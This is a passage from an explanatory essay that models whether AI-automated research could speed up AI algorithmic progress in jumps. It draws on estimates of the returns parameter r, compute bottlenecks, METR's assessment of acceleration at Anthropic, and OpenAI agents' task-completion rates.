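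A method that learned as efficiently as a brain might also need a network as large as one. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* uses a figure of 150 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells. If each synapse corresponds to one four-bit parameter, the network would need 75 terabytes of memory, about as much as 66 servers with eight H200 chips each. The computer in a recent Tesla has 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion such parameters. Such a method could therefore work in a data centre long before it worked in a car. But nobody knows how many parameters it takes to match a synapse, and Byrnes expects human-level AI to fit on a single gaming chip.

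### Experience that nobody has recorded

A better algorithm can learn more from each example, but no algorithm can learn facts that are neither in the data nor deducible from it. We can only guess how much this limit would hold back a new algorithm, because that depends on how much of a skill a system could work out from what people have already written.

Current AI training methods need a great deal of experience. Dwarkesh Patel describes companies hiring hundreds of experts to write examples and marking criteria for a single skill, such as converting old documents into polished Word files. He notes that millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended tasks, although a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. The speed of human learning suggests that a better algorithm could greatly reduce the practice AI needs.

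Some systems already replace part of that practice with predictions from a learned model. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes Dreamer 4, which learned to predict what happens in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised entirely within its own predictions and learned to collect diamonds without playing the real game. In another experiment, it learned most of the effects of a player's actions when only 100 of those hours included the keyboard and mouse inputs. EfficientZero V2, which also plans with a learned model, beat the human score in 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play, but in Private Eye it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people.

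Both systems practised in games, where the rules are fixed and results arrive immediately. Some other kinds of experience take a fixed amount of time to gather. Suppose developing a system for planting crops takes 90 days of computing and 90 days of waiting for the crops to grow. By Amdahl's law, a discovery that made the computing instantaneous would only halve the total. Running many trials at once would provide more data but not shorten the wait. The same discovery could make progress in mathematics or programming many times faster, because a computer can check the results within seconds.

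## Would AI-run research make jumps larger or more frequent?

AI-run research would probably make large discoveries more frequent, because it would add a great deal of research effort. It would make them larger only if AI systems found new kinds of methods, and so far there is much more evidence that they can make small improvements to existing methods. Small improvements could still add up to a jump if they came fast enough.

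### More effort or less difficulty?

AI systems that do research add to optimization power, so by Bostrom's relation, progress can speed up even if recalcitrance rises. Suppose AI agents increase a company's research effort tenfold and its methods improve four times as fast. Each unit of effort brings 40% as much progress as before, so recalcitrance has risen 2.5-fold.

A sudden rise in effort can produce a jump without any unusually large discovery. As a simple example, suppose the efficiency of a company's methods is proportional to all the research it has ever done, and both have been growing 2.8-fold a year. AI then multiplies the company's research effort by ten overnight, and effort then resumes growing 2.8-fold a year.

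| Time since the change | Lead over the old trend | In years of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.0× | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 4.6× | 1.5 |
| 1 year | 6.8× | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 8.9× | 2.1 |

The company gains more than a year of progress in the first three months, but its lead never exceeds tenfold, or 2.2 years of progress. A one-time rise in effort therefore speeds up progress only temporarily. The company's methods will keep improving at a faster rate only if AI's contribution keeps growing.

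### When improvement feeds on itself

AI's contribution could keep growing if better methods produce better or cheaper AI researchers, who then improve the methods further. Economic models of this loop depend on a number called r, which Davidson defines as:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

Put another way, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles.

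Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses r to work out what would happen if AI took over all research on AI software while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. In its simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. The next doubling takes more papers because the easiest improvements are gone, but there are now twice as many researchers.

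| | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| **r = 0.63:** papers needed | 2 | 6 | 18 | 54 |
| Months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| **r = 1.7:** papers needed | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| Months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

In the first run, the work needed triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so progress slows. In the second, the workforce still doubles but the work needed grows by only half, so progress accelerates. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so if r is 1, every doubling takes the same time.

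Improving AI gets harder in both runs, since each doubling takes more research than the last. Progress accelerates in the second run because effort grows faster than difficulty. Eth and Davidson stress that their argument requires only ordinary improvements that feed back into research, not a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

From outside, the result could still look like a jump. In an illustrative case, efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. If r is 3, the first doubling takes a month and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Together, the five doublings produce a 32-fold gain in about 74 days, which would take 3.3 years if efficiency doubled every eight months. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and the same gain takes about 300 days.

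The fast starting rate comes from the number of AI researchers a company could run. In 2025, the chips needed to train a frontier model could run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first AI system able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. If so, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

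### Is r above 1?

Researchers can estimate r today by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast human effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
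| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They gave the most weight to image recognition, where the range was 0.8 to 2.4. The last row is much rougher. It divides the median improvement that Sherry and Thompson found for very large problems, 28% a year, by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted for factors missing from these figures. Gains from post-training and from running models faster multiply the gains in training efficiency, which could as much as double r. New abilities that no efficiency measure captures could double it again. They estimated that r is currently roughly 1 to 4. For a world with fixed hardware, they lowered this to about 0.5 to 2, and concluded that an accelerating loop was fairly likely but that nobody could be confident either way.

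The figures for OpenAI are just as inconclusive. Its staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year. If its methods improved 2.7-fold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues measured for pretraining, r would be 1.2. With Gundlach's narrower estimate of 1.6-fold, r would be 0.6, and with the sixfold rate from combined benchmarks, it would be 2.1. All three values would be lower if research input also included the growing amount of compute OpenAI uses for experiments.

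The estimates of r already measure how quickly ideas become harder to find, so the common objection that they do become harder does not refute the argument on its own. It does mean that r could later fall below 1, and r would reach zero at the limits of what software can do. Two other objections concern the data behind the estimates, which come from decades when researchers had more computing power every year.

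### Experiments need compute

AI agents can write code for a thousand experiments, but a company still needs chips to run them. If the number of chips stays fixed, adding more agents may only lengthen the wait for results.

Eth and Davidson replied that better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method made it possible to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could experiment at that scale. Researchers could also learn more from small experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and catch bugs before wasting compute. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Other work, such as improving prompts or scaffolding, needs few large experiments.

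In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily researchers can replace compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If the elasticity is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of compute, but if it is below 1, compute eventually caps the pace of research, however many researchers there are.

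Their two models gave opposite answers. The basic one estimated an elasticity of about 2.6. The other, which measured a company's compute by how many experiments it could run near the size of the largest models, estimated a value close to zero. The table shows how much this difference matters if labour and compute start out equally important and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Research output with 10× the labour | With 100× the labour |
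|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 2.6 | 4.6× | 35× |

Which of the two models is right depends on whether small experiments reveal what will work at the frontier. The transformer suggests that they often do not, because its advantage at small scale was only a fraction of its advantage in large training runs.

Training time could also slow the loop. If each generation of AI researchers takes two months to train, the next cannot arrive sooner than that. Eth and Davidson answered that a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, it could cut training time to a third and still use ten times as much effective compute. They therefore expected training time to delay an accelerating loop but not prevent it.

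### Past gains that relied on growing compute

Some of the measured rise in algorithmic efficiency came from using scale-dependent innovations in ever larger training runs. That gain isn't available when hardware is fixed, so an estimate of r that includes it is too high for that case.

Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms compare efficiency gains from 2017 to 2025 with and without growth in compute, based on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. With the actual rise in compute, efficiency grew 21,400-fold, doubling about every seven months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it would have grown only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Using the constant-compute rate would roughly halve r, so an estimate of 1.5 would fall below 1. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so progress in a period with no comparable discovery would look even slower.

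Davidson argued in November 2026 that the correction is much smaller for a company that measures its progress often. His example uses made-up numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. To match the newer model, the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP, so the company records a gain of a little over threefold:

10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

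Part of that gain exists only because the company tripled its compute. To remove it, the company trains a smaller model with the 2026 methods and 10^25 FLOP, the same compute as in 2025. Suppose the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this smaller model:

(2.5 × 10^25) / 10^25 = 2.5

The measured threefold gain therefore corresponds to a 2.5-fold gain at fixed compute. On a logarithmic scale, this lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which would reduce an r of 1.5 to about 1.1. If the company compares its methods every few months, compute grows less between measurements, so the correction is even smaller.

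Davidson's correction suits a company's internal records, which are mostly secret. Published estimates that compare methods many years apart need a correction closer to the larger of the two.

Scale dependence could also favour acceleration. Forethought's notes suggest that each increase in compute makes new methods useful that would have been useless before. If AI took over research when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP, it might find many improvements that would not help runs of 10^27 FLOP. Past progress would then be a poor guide to whether future progress would be faster or slower. Jumps might also be unevenly spaced, because AI researchers might quickly use up the methods that work at one scale and then find few large improvements until their company obtained more compute.

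### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most direct evidence that AI speeds up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying training compute, staffing, employee surveys and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

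METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4-fold. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump when the Mythos models arrived. He thought the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models ruled that out, since adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

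Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speedup and its analysis of bottlenecks, although METR reported finding none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR does not accept payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models.

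A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research effort. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explained why in three steps. The account is in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*:

1. Progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three times.
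2. Research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. If the two are equally important and compute has not grown faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in pace, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough guess for the current figure was tenfold.

Cotra compared a tenfold speedup to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times the staff, because ten people working together rarely achieve ten times as much as one.

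Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure, informally estimating that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa made a more cautious calculation based on Anthropic's statement that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. He argued that under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

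If the employees are right, Anthropic's doubled pace suggests more effort rather than less difficulty. On Cotra's assumptions, 12 times the labour with unchanged compute amounts to about 3.5 times the research input. If methods improved two to three times as fast, recalcitrance would have risen by 15% to 75%. If labour only doubled, which is Kwa's lower bound, research input would have risen 1.4-fold and recalcitrance would have fallen. The answer depends on the productivity estimate, which is the least reliable number in the calculation.

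Cotra also noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The acceleration compounds only if r stays above 1 after all the corrections for compute, and a single doubling of the pace is not enough evidence that it will. The table of the one-time rise in effort shows how a speedup can be large at first and then disappear.

### The tasks OpenAI's agents complete

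OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that serves models to users. OpenAI said people were still central to AI development.

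These rates alone would not make researchers ten times as productive. If a researcher's whole job consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks, and the 46% that agents complete took no human time, the researcher would work 1.9 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. A tenfold speedup would require agents to do 90% of the work. Agents might add more than this calculation suggests by helping with tasks they cannot finish, or by running experiments that no one would otherwise have time for.

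The extra research is also expensive, with the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers consuming up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. At that price, agents compete with experiments for a company's compute, so the assumption that labour can grow while compute stays the same may not hold for long. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI performs and how companies divide their compute. Publishing these figures regularly would make it much easier to tell a rise in research effort from a fall in the difficulty of improving AI.

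### Small improvements or new kinds of method?

AI systems are strongest at tasks where a computer can easily check their work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts very strong performance on large programming tasks of this type, as long as they need few new ideas. Such tasks include speeding up a training program and tuning an optimizer, which two AI agents did in the contest related to the NanoGPT speedrun.

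A new kind of learning algorithm is harder to check, because it may show its value only in a training run that costs millions of dollars. An automated researcher rewarded for quick, measurable gains would probably discard it, as a human researcher might.

But AI can also produce large conceptual advances when checking is easy. OpenAI's matrix multiplication proof was one such advance, and mathematicians could verify it without building anything. If theory or small experiments could accurately predict how a method behaves at scale, searching for new learning algorithms would become more like mathematics. Scarce compute might also push research towards large conceptual advances. Eth and Davidson speculated that a large AI workforce with too few chips might move away from machine learning altogether and design systems explicitly instead of training them.

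The effect on jumps depends on which kind of discovery AI makes more common. Suppose methods improve 2.8-fold a year, including the gain from one tenfold discovery every eight years. The table shows what happens if AI doubles the number of small improvements, the number of tenfold discoveries, or both.

| What AI doubles | Yearly improvement | Time between tenfold discoveries | Size of each, at the new rate |
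|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8× | 8 years | 2.2 years |
| Small improvements only | 5.9× | 8 years | 1.3 years |
| Tenfold discoveries only | 3.7× | 4 years | 1.7 years |
| Both | 7.8× | 4 years | 1.1 years |

Because AI speeds up ordinary progress, a tenfold discovery becomes a smaller jump relative to the trend in every case. If AI speeds up only small improvements, large discoveries are no more frequent and stand out less. If the trend exceeded tenfold a year, a tenfold discovery would no longer count as a jump. Jumps would become larger only if AI made discoveries bigger than any that people were likely to make, such as the core algorithm that Byrnes believes is missing.

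People outside the company might see larger steps anyway, because small improvements reach them in batches. If a company releases a new model every six months and its methods improve 2.8-fold a year, each model includes about a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency. At 7.8-fold a year, each includes about a 2.8-fold gain, which is a full year of progress at the old rate. Every release would then look like a jump compared with the earlier trend, even if no single idea behind it saved more than a few per cent of the compute.
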